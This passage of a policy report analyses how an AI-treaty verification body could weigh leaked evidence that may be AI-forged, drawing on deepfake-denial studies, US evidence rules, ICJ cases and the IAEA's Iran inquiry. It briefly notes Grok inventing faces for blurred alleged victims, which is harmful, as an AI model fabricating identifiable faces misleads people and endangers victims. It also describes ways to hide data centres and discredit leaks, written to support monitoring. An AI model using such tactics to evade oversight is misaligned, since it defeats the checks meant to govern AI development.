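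A party can also design a site to escape notice. Wasil and colleagues mention building underground, pumping the heat into a large body of water, disguising a data centre as a power plant and spreading the chips over several smaller sites. Some lawful data centres are already hard to identify from outside, such as standard Amazon ones, which can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but have no obvious external cooling fans. If an insider reports an underground site, a new picture of an empty hillside should hardly lower the body's confidence in the report, though older pictures might show spoil heaps, access roads or a power line from the construction.

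For these reasons, Baker and colleagues class satellite images as a supplement that is less robust than their six main layers of verification. That seems right for finding hidden data centres. But when a report claims there is a large building at exact coordinates, a new image may be the quickest and cheapest evidence the body can get to check it.

But the body may not always be able to buy a satellite picture. During the war with Iran in March 2026, Planet Labs lengthened its delay on high-resolution pictures of the region from four days to two weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*. The restriction covered all of Iran, allied bases and the Gulf states. Vantor blocked pictures of US and allied bases. Both companies said they were not acting on government orders, but a treaty party accused in a report would have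 reason to ask for similar limits. A two-week delay would matter little when checking for a building but a great deal when checking for a shipment of chips. The treaty could forbid parties from obstructing the body's orders for pictures. Free Sentinel-2 pictures would also still show whether a large building existed.

The United States and China could each check an accusation with their own satellites, but most other states would have to rely on commercial images or on what one of the two chose to show them. If the verification body bought commercial images itself and gave every party the original files, a small state could have its own analysts examine the evidence before voting on an inspection.

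## Denying genuine leaks as AI fakes

Before states vote on an inspection, they will also hear from the accused party, which may say that AI made the evidence. That would be true if the party were innocent, but a guilty party can say the same about a genuine memo or recording. Each forgery reported in the news makes this false denial more believable.

*Deep Fakes* (Chesney and Citron, 2019) named this benefit the liar's dividend. Chesney and Citron argued that it grows as the public learns about deepfakes, including through lessons on how to spot them, because people who know that software can fake a voice or a face are more likely to doubt authentic recordings. They also described a riskier method, in which the accused person fabricates a recording that seems to contradict the accusation.

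*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) expresses the liar's dividend as the probability that an unsigned recording is fake even though it has passed a detector. In an invented example, 100 genuine recordings and 20 fakes are in circulation, all unsigned, and a detector passes 95 of the genuine ones and 10 of the fakes. About 10% of the recordings that pass are fake. If cameras had signed 90% of the genuine recordings, only about 10 unsigned genuine ones would pass alongside the 10 fakes, and about 51% of the unsigned recordings that pass would be fake. Wider use of signatures would make it easier to dismiss an insider who could not sign a recording.

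### Experiments with voters

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five online experiments run with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read about or watched one of four real incidents in which a politician said something insensitive or embarrassing. In four of the experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician, while others saw a false claim that the story was misinformation or, for video, a deepfake. One version of the claim stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and the other blamed political opponents.

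Among participants who had read about the incident, the two versions of the claim raised support for the politician by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations. In the first experiment, the share who said they would not support the politician fell from 44% to 32–34%. Among participants who had watched the video, three of four tests showed no significant effect. In the fourth, from November 2022, the claim that blamed opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations.

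The result for text is weaker evidence about AI than it seems, because the politicians alleged misinformation in general rather than AI fakery. That claim worked better than an apology but not significantly better than a plain denial. It is also unclear how many people believed it. In the last experiment, the share who thought the politician had made the remark fell from 44% to about 35%, but earlier experiments, which asked a vaguer question, showed no clear change.

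Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) found a larger effect with video in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*. In early 2024 they showed 182 German participants genuine footage of one of two US state politicians slurring through a speech. Participants who then read a false claim that the video was a deepfake rated the politician's leadership about 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who read an apology. But an apology confirms the misconduct, which probably explains much of the gap. Only about 0.2 of the 1.2 points came from a stronger belief that someone had manipulated the video. The experiment had no group in which the politician stayed silent, so it does not contradict Schiff and colleagues' weak results for video.

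People may also be getting more suspicious of genuine recordings. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, had 1,768 people judge voice clips in an online game. The players correctly identified 64.1% of the genuine clips, compared with 72.7% in a 2021 study that used the same game, while accuracy on fakes barely changed (72.9% to 71.2%). A listener's verdict that a clip is fake was therefore weaker evidence of forgery in the newer study, where players were 2.0 times as likely to call a fake clip fake as a genuine one, down from 2.7 times in 2021. Some of the drop may have other causes, since the players were volunteers and at least some of the genuine clips came from newer collections.

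Governments that vote on an inspection differ from ordinary voters, but they also have loyalties. Schiff and colleagues found that blaming opponents worked best among members of the politician's own party, though it also gained some support from the other side. An ally of the accused government might use the claim that a rival forged the leak as a respectable reason to vote against the inspection, even if it didn't believe the claim.

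### Genuine recordings called fake

Lawyers have already tried to dismiss evidence in court as deepfakes. According to the Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, Tesla's lawyers argued that a court should not use Elon Musk's past remarks about the safety of self-driving cars because the recordings could be deepfakes. A lawyer for Guy Reffitt, who was charged over the 2021 attack on the US Capitol, also claimed that the prosecution's evidence was deepfaked.

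The human rights organisation WITNESS runs a service that connects journalists and fact-checkers with forensic experts. About a third of the cases sent to it involve authentic material that someone has wrongly called AI-made, according to WITNESS's *Public Comment on the Role of Generative AI in Elections* (2026). In Ghana, a vice-presidential candidate claimed that a real recording of his campaign speech was doctored. The share among all leaks is probably lower, because people send the service material that is already in dispute. Some of the false labels are honest mistakes, as when many people online dismissed a genuine video of Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu in a coffee shop as a deepfake.

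Experts find it harder to show that a recording is genuine than to show that it is fake, according to *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025). In one case, experts examined a leaked call in which former Bolivian president Evo Morales seemed to plan to disrupt an election. They received only a recording of the leaked audio playing on another device. A linguist who is a native Spanish speaker helped confirm that the call was authentic by studying the speech rhythms and grammar.

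Experts can also compare a disputed voice with undisputed samples, but this is easier when the speaker is a former president than when the speaker is a little-known engineer. If a leak contained the engineer's voice, the best samples might be in the accused developer's meeting recordings.

### Planting fakes to discredit a leak

A guilty party can prepare its denial before anything leaks. It could send the verification body several clumsy fakes about its own hidden site, such as memos that carry an AI watermark. After the body exposed them, a genuine memo about the site would look like another fake.

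The body can limit the damage by reasoning carefully about what an exposed fake proves. If it thought a violation was 5% likely before the fakes arrived, it should return to about 5% after exposing them, and go lower only if such fakes are more common when no violation has occurred. Someone is evidently forging memos about the site, so the next memo deserves less weight than it would have had, but outside corroboration should count as much as before. The tactic is also risky for the guilty party, because it draws attention to a site that perhaps nobody suspected.

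False items can also get mixed into a real leak. Chesney and Citron describe how both the attackers and their target did this before France's 2017 presidential election. Russian operatives trying to defeat Emmanuel Macron stole a large number of messages and documents, altered some of them and published many. Macron's team had planted false documents in its own system to make stolen material harder to trust. Chesney and Citron say these planted documents helped the operation fail, as did traces that led back to the attackers and a lack of truly damaging material. They don't mention AI in their account, and the forgeries were ordinary.

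Macron's team used decoys to defend itself against thieves, but a developer with a hidden project could also fill its folders with them. An insider who copied a folder would unknowingly take some decoys, and the developer could expose those as fakes and dismiss the rest of the leak. It could even call a genuine memo a decoy. The verification body could reject that claim unless the developer had registered the memo's hash as a decoy before the leak. It would also have to limit the number of registered decoys, or a guilty developer could register its real memos.

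The fakes that circulated around the Epstein files in early 2026 included many made with AI. On 30 January, the US Department of Justice released more than 3 million pages about Jeffrey Epstein. DW's *Fact check* (2026) examined some of the most widely shared fakes that followed:

- AI-generated pictures seemed to show Epstein alive in Israel. A larger version of one carried a visible Gemini watermark.
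- A video seemed to show Epstein and Donald Trump at a party with children. Someone had used AI to animate a real photograph from 1997, in which there were no children.
- Another video added AI-generated girls to real NBC footage of the two men.

People also asked Grok to reveal the faces of alleged victims in blurred pictures, and it invented faces.

Altered versions of real pictures are especially useful to someone who wants to deny the originals, because exposing the alterations can seem to discredit the originals too. In this case, anyone could check whether the department had published a document. An anonymous leak has no official copy, so it is harder to tell the real items from a false one that someone adds as the leak is passed on.

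If the verification body distrusted a whole leak because of one false item, as the Venergy tribunal's principle suggests, it would reward whoever planted that item. It should judge each file separately unless it has reason to think the source made the fake.

A guilty party can also keep poor records. A hidden team could use a chat system that deletes messages after a day and leave its work out of the developer's logs. Even if a screenshot from that system were genuine, nobody could compare it with the original messages.

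### When a denial fails

In July 2023, the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol claimed that AI had produced a leaked recording of him talking with other political figures. The recording was authentic, according to *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2026), which analysed 105 of the most-liked replies to Ardol's statement. Of these replies, 91.4% expressed distrust of the statement and 1.9% expressed trust. Many people thought AI could not have produced the recording's inside jokes, local jargon and overlapping voices.

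That argument would be weaker today, and a forger with inside knowledge can supply the jargon, as the Pikesville case showed. Other replies pointed to Ardol's reputation. Mohamed also found that 82.1% of replies to a post containing a deepfake of Sudan's army chief expressed distrust of the post, but few mentioned AI. People seem to have relied more on their opinion of the speaker or the person posting than on the recording. An unpopular party might therefore struggle to convince the public that a leak about it is fake, even when it is.

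Leaked material is much harder to deny once someone who appears in it confirms that it is genuine, as Cybernews reports Dougan did with his leaked files. A verification body could separately interview the people named in a leaked memo, if this would not expose the source.

Outside records can defeat a denial even if everyone named in a leaked memo stays silent. If an electricity meter confirms the time of a crash that the memo describes, a party that says AI wrote the memo would still have to explain the meter reading.

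### Requiring a denial that can be checked

Tesla's lawyers argued only that the recordings of Musk *could* be fake. Anyone can make such a claim with almost no risk, because nobody can show that it is a lie. A treaty could require an accused party to give a reasoned denial, stating what is false and why. If the party disputes a recording, it should say whether the meeting took place and where the alleged speaker was at the time. If it claims that someone altered a memo, it should produce the unaltered version.

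A detector's result would not be a sufficient reason to dismiss a leak as fake. Wojciak and anlen describe a video from a court case against protesters in Georgia that a tool flagged as AI because of blurred areas and a red circle someone had added to point out a detail. An insider who blurred a colleague's face could trigger the same false alarm.

The verification body should get the denial in writing before it reveals any corroboration. If the party states that no chips left a building that night, and a sealed camera shows crates leaving, the false statement is itself evidence against the party. But an honest official can make a mistake, so the party should have a chance to check its records and correct its answer first.

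To protect the source, the body could ask about deliveries at several sites over a whole month, without mentioning the memo. It would then get a less specific denial.

### Access to the originals

The body may need the developer's records to check a reasoned denial. If the party refuses to show them, the body could draw an adverse inference, treating the refusal as a sign that the records would hurt the party's case.

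An innocent party cannot produce the original of a forged memo, because none exists, so the body should instead ask to examine the place where an original would be, such as the mail server's records for the date on the memo. Any adverse inference would then rest on a refusal to allow this examination, and the party would not have to prove its innocence.

Missing records need a similar rule, or a guilty party would delete its files and say it had nothing to show. Suppose, using invented figures, that honest developers accidentally lose 2% of their daily records, while 60% of guilty ones delete the record for the day in question. A missing record for that day would then be 30 times as likely from a guilty developer as from an honest one. The rule works only if the treaty requires developers to keep these records.

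The main objection to drawing adverse inferences from a refusal of access is that innocent parties have secrets too. A mail server may hold model designs, security plans and employees' private messages. A rival could also forge a memo to force a developer to open its systems. Suppose 50% of innocent parties would refuse full access for such reasons, compared with 80% of guilty ones. A refusal would then have a likelihood ratio of only 1.6, which would raise a 5% probability of a violation to about 8%.

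Limited access would answer much of this objection. An examiner acceptable to both sides could search the records on the developer's premises, take no copies and report only the answers to questions agreed beforehand. The developer could hide unrelated material if the examiner could confirm it was unrelated. An innocent party would then have much less reason to refuse. If refusals fell to 5% among innocent parties and 60% among guilty ones, the likelihood ratio of a refusal would rise to 12, and a refusal would raise the probability of a violation from 5% to about 39%.

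The examiner would have to choose which days to search and arrive quickly, because a guilty party could use any delay to alter its records. On the same figures, 40% of guilty parties would still accept, perhaps because they had already moved the evidence. Acceptance alone would lower the probability of a violation only from 5% to about 2%.

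## Rules of evidence for material that may be AI-generated

When an accused party calls a leak fake, the verification body needs a rule about who must prove what. Courts have such rules, but most date from a time when a convincing forgery took skill. American judges are debating whether to change theirs. Disputes between states are a closer model for a treaty, because the International Court of Justice, like a treaty's verification body, cannot force a government to hand over evidence.

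### A low threshold for authenticity

Rule 901(a) of the US Federal Rules of Evidence requires whoever offers an item in court to produce only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the item is what they say it is. A judge who thinks a recording is 40% likely to be genuine, but accepts that a reasonable juror could put the figure at 60%, should let the jury hear it and decide whether it is genuine.

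National Law Review's *The Rules of Evidence Are AI-Resilient* gives an example of how easy forgery weakens this rule. A victim emails the police threatening voicemails from a former partner. The calls came from a blocked number, the victim's phone is gone, and the former partner says the voice is a deepfake. The victim's testimony that they recognise the voice would normally be enough to authenticate the voicemails under Rule 901(a). This made sense when few people could imitate a voice well enough to fool someone who knew it. Commercial software can now clone a voice from one minute of clear audio, so the victim could honestly mistake a clone for the former partner.

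*Authenticity of disclosed documents and AI* (Hopkins and Carvalho, 2026) explains that courts in England and Australia go further and presume that documents are genuine. In England, a party accepts the authenticity of whatever the other side discloses unless it serves a notice in time. If it does, the side relying on the document must bring evidence that it is genuine. Hopkins and Carvalho trace the presumption to three assumptions: litigants rarely use fakes knowingly, a convincing forgery is expensive, and a litigant caught using one is punished severely. AI has undermined the assumption that forgery is expensive. None of the three can be relied on for anonymous reports to a verification body, because some senders will be hostile states and an anonymous sender has little to lose.

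Hopkins and Carvalho doubt that many litigators would want to abolish the presumption. Even a modest lawsuit can involve thousands of documents, and having to prove each one would favour the richer side.

### A draft rule for deepfakes

The committee of judges and lawyers that proposes changes to the American rules has drafted a new Rule 901(c) for disputes like the one over the voicemails. Its chair, Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, set out the current text in May. The draft has two steps:

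1. A party that says generative AI fabricated an item, in whole or in part, must present "evidence sufficient to support a finding of fabrication".
2. If the party does so, the court can admit the item only if the proponent shows that it is more likely than not authentic.

The challenger must also give reasonable notice before trial, unless the court decides otherwise. At the first step, the challenger only has to show that a reasonable person could find fabrication, not that it is likely. The judge then decides the matter on her own view of the evidence, so the recording she thought 40% likely to be genuine would stay out. A witness who recognised the voice would ordinarily no longer be enough to get the recording admitted.

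The first step guards against the liar's dividend, since a bare claim of "deepfake" would not oblige the proponent to prove anything. The draft's explanatory note also deals with lawyers who argue that nobody can trust any recording. It cites *United States v. Peterson* (2019), in which an appeal court approved a judge's refusal to let the defence demonstrate how easily someone can fake a text message. Nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in that case. A verification body could likewise refuse to hear a general argument that AI can forge anything.

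A treaty rule should cover every fabrication, however it was made, rather than copy the draft's limit to fabrication by generative AI. With that limit, figures that someone changed in an ordinary PDF editor, as in Venergy, could still be admitted under the lower standard. The two sides might also argue at length about which software made a fake.

### What American judges have seen

The committee decided in May that a change to Rule 901 was not warranted for now, because few courts had faced the problem. It relied partly on a survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts. The Center's report of 25 March is in the meeting papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026).

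The Center invited all federal district, magistrate and bankruptcy judges, and those of two specialist courts, to respond in January. Of the 931 who responded (45%), 15 said a litigant had challenged a video, photograph or audio recording as a deepfake. Across 2024 and 2025, ten of them had seen one such challenge, one had seen two, and four had seen three or four, for a total of 24 to 28.

The Center could find only four of the cases from the details the judges gave. In one, the challenger's expert report arrived too late. Another concerned a zoomed-in clip of genuine footage, and the court's files on a third contained no record of a dispute. The fourth involved a dishonest informant. None shows how a court would resolve a deepfake challenge on its merits.

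Among judges with no experience of a challenge, 487 of 889 (55%) wanted an amendment to the rules, compared with 5 of the 15 (33%) who had experienced one. The second group is too small to conclude much from the difference.

The survey is weak evidence that fakes are rare. It counted challenges, so it missed any fake that nobody questioned. It also left out state courts and written documents, and documents would probably make up most insider evidence.

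The Texas informant's case is the closest of the four to a planted report. The informant gave the US government false audiovisual evidence, and a grand jury indicted an innocent person because of it. The government later asked the court to dismiss the case and gave no explanation on the docket. The details came out in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice in January 2026.

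Citing this as an AI forgery would be wrong, because the Center calls the evidence false but does not say how the informant made it. The commentator Brinsa (2026) likewise writes in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* that nobody has established that generative AI produced it. Whatever the method, investigators trusted material from someone they regarded as an insider, and no judge ruled on its authenticity before or after the indictment.

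In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a 2025 California case, plaintiffs without a lawyer submitted a video of a witness testifying. Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed that the witness's face hardly moved and that her mannerisms seemed to repeat. She concluded that AI had generated the video and dismissed the case. Heaton, Cleary and Navin call the video "incredibly primitive" in *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts*, and they made a more convincing version with a popular consumer model. Looking for visible flaws, as Kolakowski did, would probably not expose a fake made today.

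Heaton and colleagues also describe a Florida woman who spent two days in jail after her former boyfriend allegedly used AI to fabricate text messages from her. Prosecutors took eight months to drop the charges. Text messages and leaked chat logs have no face or voice to examine, so a judge would have nothing like the clues Kolakowski had.

### Whether to change the rules now

Supporters of the current rules argue that courts have handled new technology before. *The Rules of Evidence Are AI-Resilient* points out that a Florida court in 1988 assessed DNA evidence by building on a standard from 1923. On this view, the existing rules are adequate, but judges need training in what AI can do. Canada is taking a similar approach. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) reports that new guidance for judges there applies existing law. Under the guidance,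 a judge should neither accept a deepfake claim merely because the technology exists nor dismiss it without consideration.

Critics of waiting reply that rules take years to change. Rebecca Delfino, a law professor, wanted judges rather than juries to decide authenticity. In her view, juries cannot reliably detect deepfakes. She told Law360 that the committee's caution would leave judges without new tools for at least three to five years (*Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*). National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) adds that, in the meantime, one court may admit evidence that another would exclude, depending on how comfortable the judge is with the technology.

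The committee compromised by keeping 901(c) ready in case it is needed. That seems sensible for courts that have seen perhaps 28 challenges, but treaty drafters should not do the same. They are writing rules from scratch, and the parties will find it much harder to agree on a burden of proof once one of them has been accused.

At a meeting in Boston on 15 October, experts from OpenAI and Meta warned the committee that audio and video would become harder to authenticate. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) says the committee appears split. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the whole AI project. As of December 2026, Rule 901(c) is still a working draft.

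### Evidence that everyone agrees came from AI

The committee's other proposal, Rule 707, has nothing to do with forgery. It covers output that the proponent admits came from a machine, such as a program's finding that two faces match. If a human expert gave that opinion, Rule 702 would require the proponent to show that it:

- would help the judge or jury
- rests on sufficient facts or data
- comes from reliable principles and methods
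- applies those methods reliably to the case

A proponent can at present try to avoid these requirements by offering the output without an expert. Rule 707 would close that gap.

The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the rule for comment, with the Department of Justice opposed. The published text referred to "machine-generated" evidence, and WLF (2026), a legal advocacy group, objected that this would literally cover a computer printout. The American Association for Justice worried about the rule's effect on surveillance footage and location data, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Others worried that poorer litigants could not afford the experts. Supporters, including the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that prosecutors and others already offer AI output without an expert, especially in criminal cases.

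The May 2026 revision of proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 changes the wording to "artificial intelligence", ordinarily requires an expert, and adds a duty to give notice. The committee held the revision back for further study. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that the rule was more than three years from taking effect in any form.

A verification body would need something like Rule 707 for its own tools. If the body called a memo fake because a detector had flagged it, the source's side would want to know whether anyone had tested that detector on similar documents. The explanatory note to the draft rule lists useful questions, including whether independent evaluators have tested the system and whether others can reproduce the result. Makers of commercial detectors may refuse to reveal their training data and error rates.

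### How the International Court of Justice weighs evidence

American rules of admissibility exist largely to protect juries from bad evidence. The International Court of Justice has no jury, and its judges admit almost anything the states submit and decide how much weight to give it.

In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice warned that many reports of the same fact may all derive from one source, and are then worth no more as evidence than that source. In *Democratic Republic of the Congo v. Uganda* (2005), it said it would treat material prepared specially for the case with caution, and gave more weight to statements that went against the interests of the state making them. These practices are well suited to a time when documents are easy to forge, because they depend on where evidence came from, which a language model cannot improve by writing better.

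The Court requires stronger proof for more serious charges. In its 2007 judgment on genocide in Bosnia, it required evidence that was "fully conclusive", but it attaches no number to this phrase. If a verification body took it to mean a 98% probability, and started from a 5% probability of a violation, it would need evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 931. To find that a violation was more likely than not, it would need a ratio above 19. A leaked document with a ratio of 2 and an independent source with a ratio of 20 would have a combined ratio of 40, which meets the lower standard but is far below the higher one.

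In the Court's first case, *Corfu Channel* (1949), Britain alleged that Yugoslav ships had laid the mines that damaged two British destroyers in Albanian waters. An insider, a former Yugoslav naval officer, testified that he had seen mines being loaded. The Court declined to rule on his sincerity and held that his account did not prove so serious a charge.

Britain still won its claim that Albania was responsible for the explosions. Naval experts whom the Court sent to the Albanian coast reported that lookouts there must have noticed anyone laying mines. The Court reasoned that because a state controls its own territory, its accuser often cannot get direct proof. It therefore allowed the accuser to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, as long as the conclusion leaves no reasonable doubt. A state accused of hiding a data centre has the same control over access to direct proof.

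The Court was more cautious about drawing conclusions from secrecy. When Britain refused to produce certain naval orders, the judges noted the refusal but inferred nothing from it. Drafters who want a treaty to allow adverse inferences should therefore write that permission into the text and not rely on judges or inspectors to adopt the practice.

### Qatar's 82 documents

The Court's best-known dispute over forged documents came decades before generative AI. Qatar and Bahrain both claimed the Hawar Islands, and in 1996 Qatar filed historical documents that supported its claim. A year later, Bahrain challenged 82 of them as forgeries.

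The Court asked Qatar for a report on the authenticity of the 82 documents. In September 1998, Qatar announced that it would no longer rely on any of them, and acknowledged that its own experts disagreed about whether they were physically genuine. The Court recorded Qatar's decision and never ruled on whether the documents were forged or who might have forged them. In 2001 it awarded the islands to Bahrain, relying on a British decision of 1939.

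Bahrain took a year to challenge the documents, and Qatar took another year to stop relying on them, even though experts could examine the physical documents. A verification body would have far less time, and a text file would give it much less to examine. Bahrain also knew who had submitted the documents and could demand an explanation, which a verification body could not do with an anonymous leak.

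Qatar suffered no formal penalty for relying on the disputed documents. Yves Fortier, the judge Bahrain appointed for the case, criticised the Court for passing over the episode. A treaty could require any party that submits evidence to explain in writing how it got each item and to produce the original on request. It could also require a public record of items that a party later withdraws. These rules would give states a reason to check their evidence before submitting it, but they would not deter a state that sends its forgeries anonymously.

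### Custody of files and disclosure of AI use

The Berkeley Protocol, which the UN human rights office and the University of California, Berkeley, released in 2020, is a guide to using material found online to investigate serious crimes. Under the protocol, investigators should keep each item as they found it, compute its hash, and record who handled it and when. They should then examine the source, the file's technical data, and whether the content fits other known facts.

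The protocol is for publicly available material, so it does not cover confidential leaks, but its steps for preserving files still apply to them. The body cannot know what happened to a file before it arrived, but it can prove that nothing has changed since. The custody record would need a code in place of the insider's name.

Guidance for private arbitration, where the two sides choose their own judges, is newer. The Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center's 2024 guidelines forbid parties to falsify evidence with AI. Arbitrators can respond by excluding the evidence, drawing adverse inferences or ordering the offender to pay more of the costs. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators' 2025 guideline lets arbitrators require disclosure of AI use that may affect the evidence.

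A body could ask insiders the same question, but the curl project's experience suggests that it should not expect forgers to answer truthfully.

### Without subpoenas, cross-examination or perjury

The second step of Rule 901(c) would work badly for leaks. In court, the proponent is present and often has the original file or knows who made it. An anonymous engineer may have only a photograph of a screen, while the accused developer has the mail server. If the verification body required proof of authenticity before considering a leak, the developer could meet the first step by citing a detector that flagged the leak as AI-generated, then stay silent while the engineer failed the second.

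It would be better to keep the first step and replace the second. If a party gives a specific reason for calling an item fake, the body should investigate that reason, and the party should have to open the relevant records under limited access. Meanwhile the item would stay in the file with whatever weight it deserved. A memo that is only 40% likely to be genuine could not support a finding of violation, but it might name a building or a supplier that the body can check. How much evidence should justify an inspection is a separate question.

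The body also cannot cross-examine a source it has never met. It could take questions from the accused party, remove any that might identify the source, and send the rest, mixed with its own, through the anonymous channel. A forger could use a language model to answer within seconds, so the answers would be weak evidence until an outside record confirmed one of them.

Perjury penalties are the hardest to replace. A court can jail a lying witness, as the Texas informant's prosecution shows, but a verification body could not punish a foreign intelligence officer. The body could ask parties to make knowingly false reports a crime under their own laws, as many already do for false reports to the police. But an accused government could then prosecute a truthful insider for lying, which would be dangerous in a treaty meant partly to protect whistleblowers. The treaty should allow such a prosecution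 only after the body has found that the person knowingly submitted a forgery.

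## From an unconfirmed leak to an inspection

A verification body could adopt the rule that an uncorroborated leak may open an inquiry but cannot establish a violation. The corroboration has to come from a source the accuser could not have controlled. A chip supplier's email with a valid DKIM signature partly meets that condition, but a second memo from the same leaker does not.

The arithmetic mostly supports the rule. Even a document with a likelihood ratio of 20 would raise the probability of a violation to 98% only if the body already thought a violation 71% likely. A suspicion that strong should rest on other evidence, which the body could cite.

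### The documents about Iran

The IAEA followed much the same rule in its longest dispute over leaked documents. In 2005 it learned of material from one member state suggesting that Iran had worked on a nuclear weapon. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2011) describes more than a thousand pages of letters, reports, slides, videos and engineering drawings, which the agency called the "alleged studies documentation". The material covered producing a uranium compound called green salt, testing high explosives, and modifying a missile to carry a new payload.

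The agency had recently dealt with forgeries. In March 2003 it told the UN Security Council that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. One letter bore the name of a foreign minister who had left office about a decade before its date. A forger with a language model could easily avoid that mistake now.

In early 2008 the agency showed Iran some of the newer material. Iran replied in May with a 117-page assessment that confirmed some names of people, places and organisations but called the documents "forged" and the data "fabricated", mainly citing faults of form and format. The reply settled little, since a forger can use real names and genuine working papers can be untidy.

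The agency asked the member state what forensic tests it had run and where the material came from. More than ten member states also supplied information, including financial records and details of purchases and foreign travel. The agency gathered satellite images and published research, and interviewed people who had been involved. It learned that a foreign explosives expert had been in Iran from about 1996 to 2002, and confirmed this through three separate sources, including the expert himself. Iran said he was there to help make tiny diamonds, and confirming his presence did not establish why he was there.

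In November 2011 the agency judged the information "overall, credible", partly because the sources agreed on technical details, names and dates. Agreement within the documents would be weaker evidence today, because a language model can keep a thousand pages consistent. Agreement between states is better evidence if they collected their information separately, but outsiders cannot tell whether some of the ten states had shared intelligence.

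In 2015, the agency was finally able to check some places in person. According to the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015), the documents described three workshops as having made parts for the missile project. Inspectors visited the two still in business and found that they matched the descriptions. The match showed that whoever wrote the documents knew about real workshops, but it didn't show what those workshops had made.

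Other information suggested that Iran had installed a large cylinder for explosive tests at Parchin, a military complex. The agency requested access in February 2012 and got it in September 2015. Between those dates, satellite images showed Iran covering the main building, replacing parts of its walls and roof, demolishing five other structures and scraping the ground. The cylinder was not there when the agency's director general visited. Iran said it had always used the building to store chemicals for explosives, but samples contained no trace of long-term storage of such chemicals. Iran also produced an aerial photograph to dispute the agency's satellite images. The agency then obtained new images from other sources, which again indicated a large cylinder at the site in 2000.

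The strength of the agency's 2015 conclusions varied with what it had found outside the documents:

| Subject | Evidence beyond the documents | Conclusion in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation of the work | Iran confirmed much of the information about the structures involved | Before the end of 2003, Iran had a structure suitable for coordinating work relevant to a nuclear weapon |
| Fitting a payload to a missile | Two workshops matched their descriptions | The workshops exist |
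| Preparing a nuclear test | Nothing new since 2011 | None beyond noting the lack of new information |
| Firing system for the payload | Nothing new since 2011 | None beyond noting the lack of new information |

Iran denied that it had a coordinated weapons programme. The agency concluded in its closing assessment, reprinted in USIP's *UN Report on Iran's Past Nuclear Program*, that the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and acquiring some relevant skills. It had no credible indications of such work after 2009.

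This history supports the rule. The documents led to an inquiry, and the IAEA drew firm conclusions only where it had other evidence. But the inquiry took ten years, while a prohibited training run can take days. A treaty would need to set deadlines for answers and grant inspectors access that the IAEA did not have in this case.

### One memo and one meter reading

Suppose a verification body thinks it 5% likely that a party is running a hidden training project. It then receives an anonymous memo, with a likelihood ratio of 2, which says that the chips at a named site were shut down from noon on 9 June until the next morning. The body asks the electricity company for the site's readings. It puts the chance of a matching drop at 75% if the allegation is true, allowing for a small error in the memo's timing, and at 5% if the allegation is false, allowing for coincidence. A matching drop therefore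 has a likelihood ratio of 75/5 = 15.

| Evidence so far | Odds of a violation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| Memo (ratio 2) | 2 to 19 | 10% |
| Matching meter reading (ratio 15) | 30 to 19 | 61% |
| Second memo from the same source (ratio 1.1) | 33 to 19 | 63% |

The second memo adds little because it is not independent of the first. The ratio of 1.1 assumes that the source would send a second memo 55% of the time if the allegation were true and 50% if it were false. If the body treated the second memo as coming from an independent witness and gave it a ratio of 2, its estimate would be 76%, which is too high. The second memo's ratio could also be below 1, since an honest insider may have only one memo while a forger can always write more.

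The reading could also have reduced suspicion of the party. If it had shown no matching drop, the probability would have fallen from 10% to just under 3%, lower than before the memo arrived.

The ratio of 15 assumes that the accuser had not seen the readings. A rival intelligence service that had obtained them could write a memo that matched them. Even if the ratio is right, a probability of 61% is too low for a finding of violation, because nearly four in ten such allegations would be false. To reach 98%, the body would need further evidence with a combined ratio of about 31. Inspectors could easily provide that evidence if they found 4,000 undeclared chips in the building.

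### Five responses to unclear evidence

Baker and colleagues list five increasingly forceful responses to ambiguous findings. They do not say how much evidence each requires, but the inquiry rule suggests some minimums:

| Response | What the body would do | Evidence that should suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification | Put questions to the party, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts | A leak with a specific claim that no reliable record rules out |
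| Focused investigation | Take more samples, hold more interviews and order more images of one site or team | A claim that outside records could confirm, or an evasive answer from the party |
| More intrusive verification | Demand more detailed test results and, in the end, read the developer's code | At least one important fact confirmed by a source the accuser could not control |
| Precautionary pause | Have the party turn off some or all of its AI clusters | The same, plus signs that a violation is under way and could finish before the inquiry does |
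| Partial penalty or threat | Apply part of a penalty, or a full penalty with some probability | Several suspicious findings from the body's own instruments or inspections |

In the example, the memo alone would justify the first two responses. The matching meter reading would justify the third.

A pause needs more evidence because it is expensive. At the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for renting a chip, turning off 100,000 chips costs $4.8 million a day. A pause also stops only the clusters that the body knows about, so if a memo alleges a hidden data centre, pausing the party's declared ones may achieve nothing.

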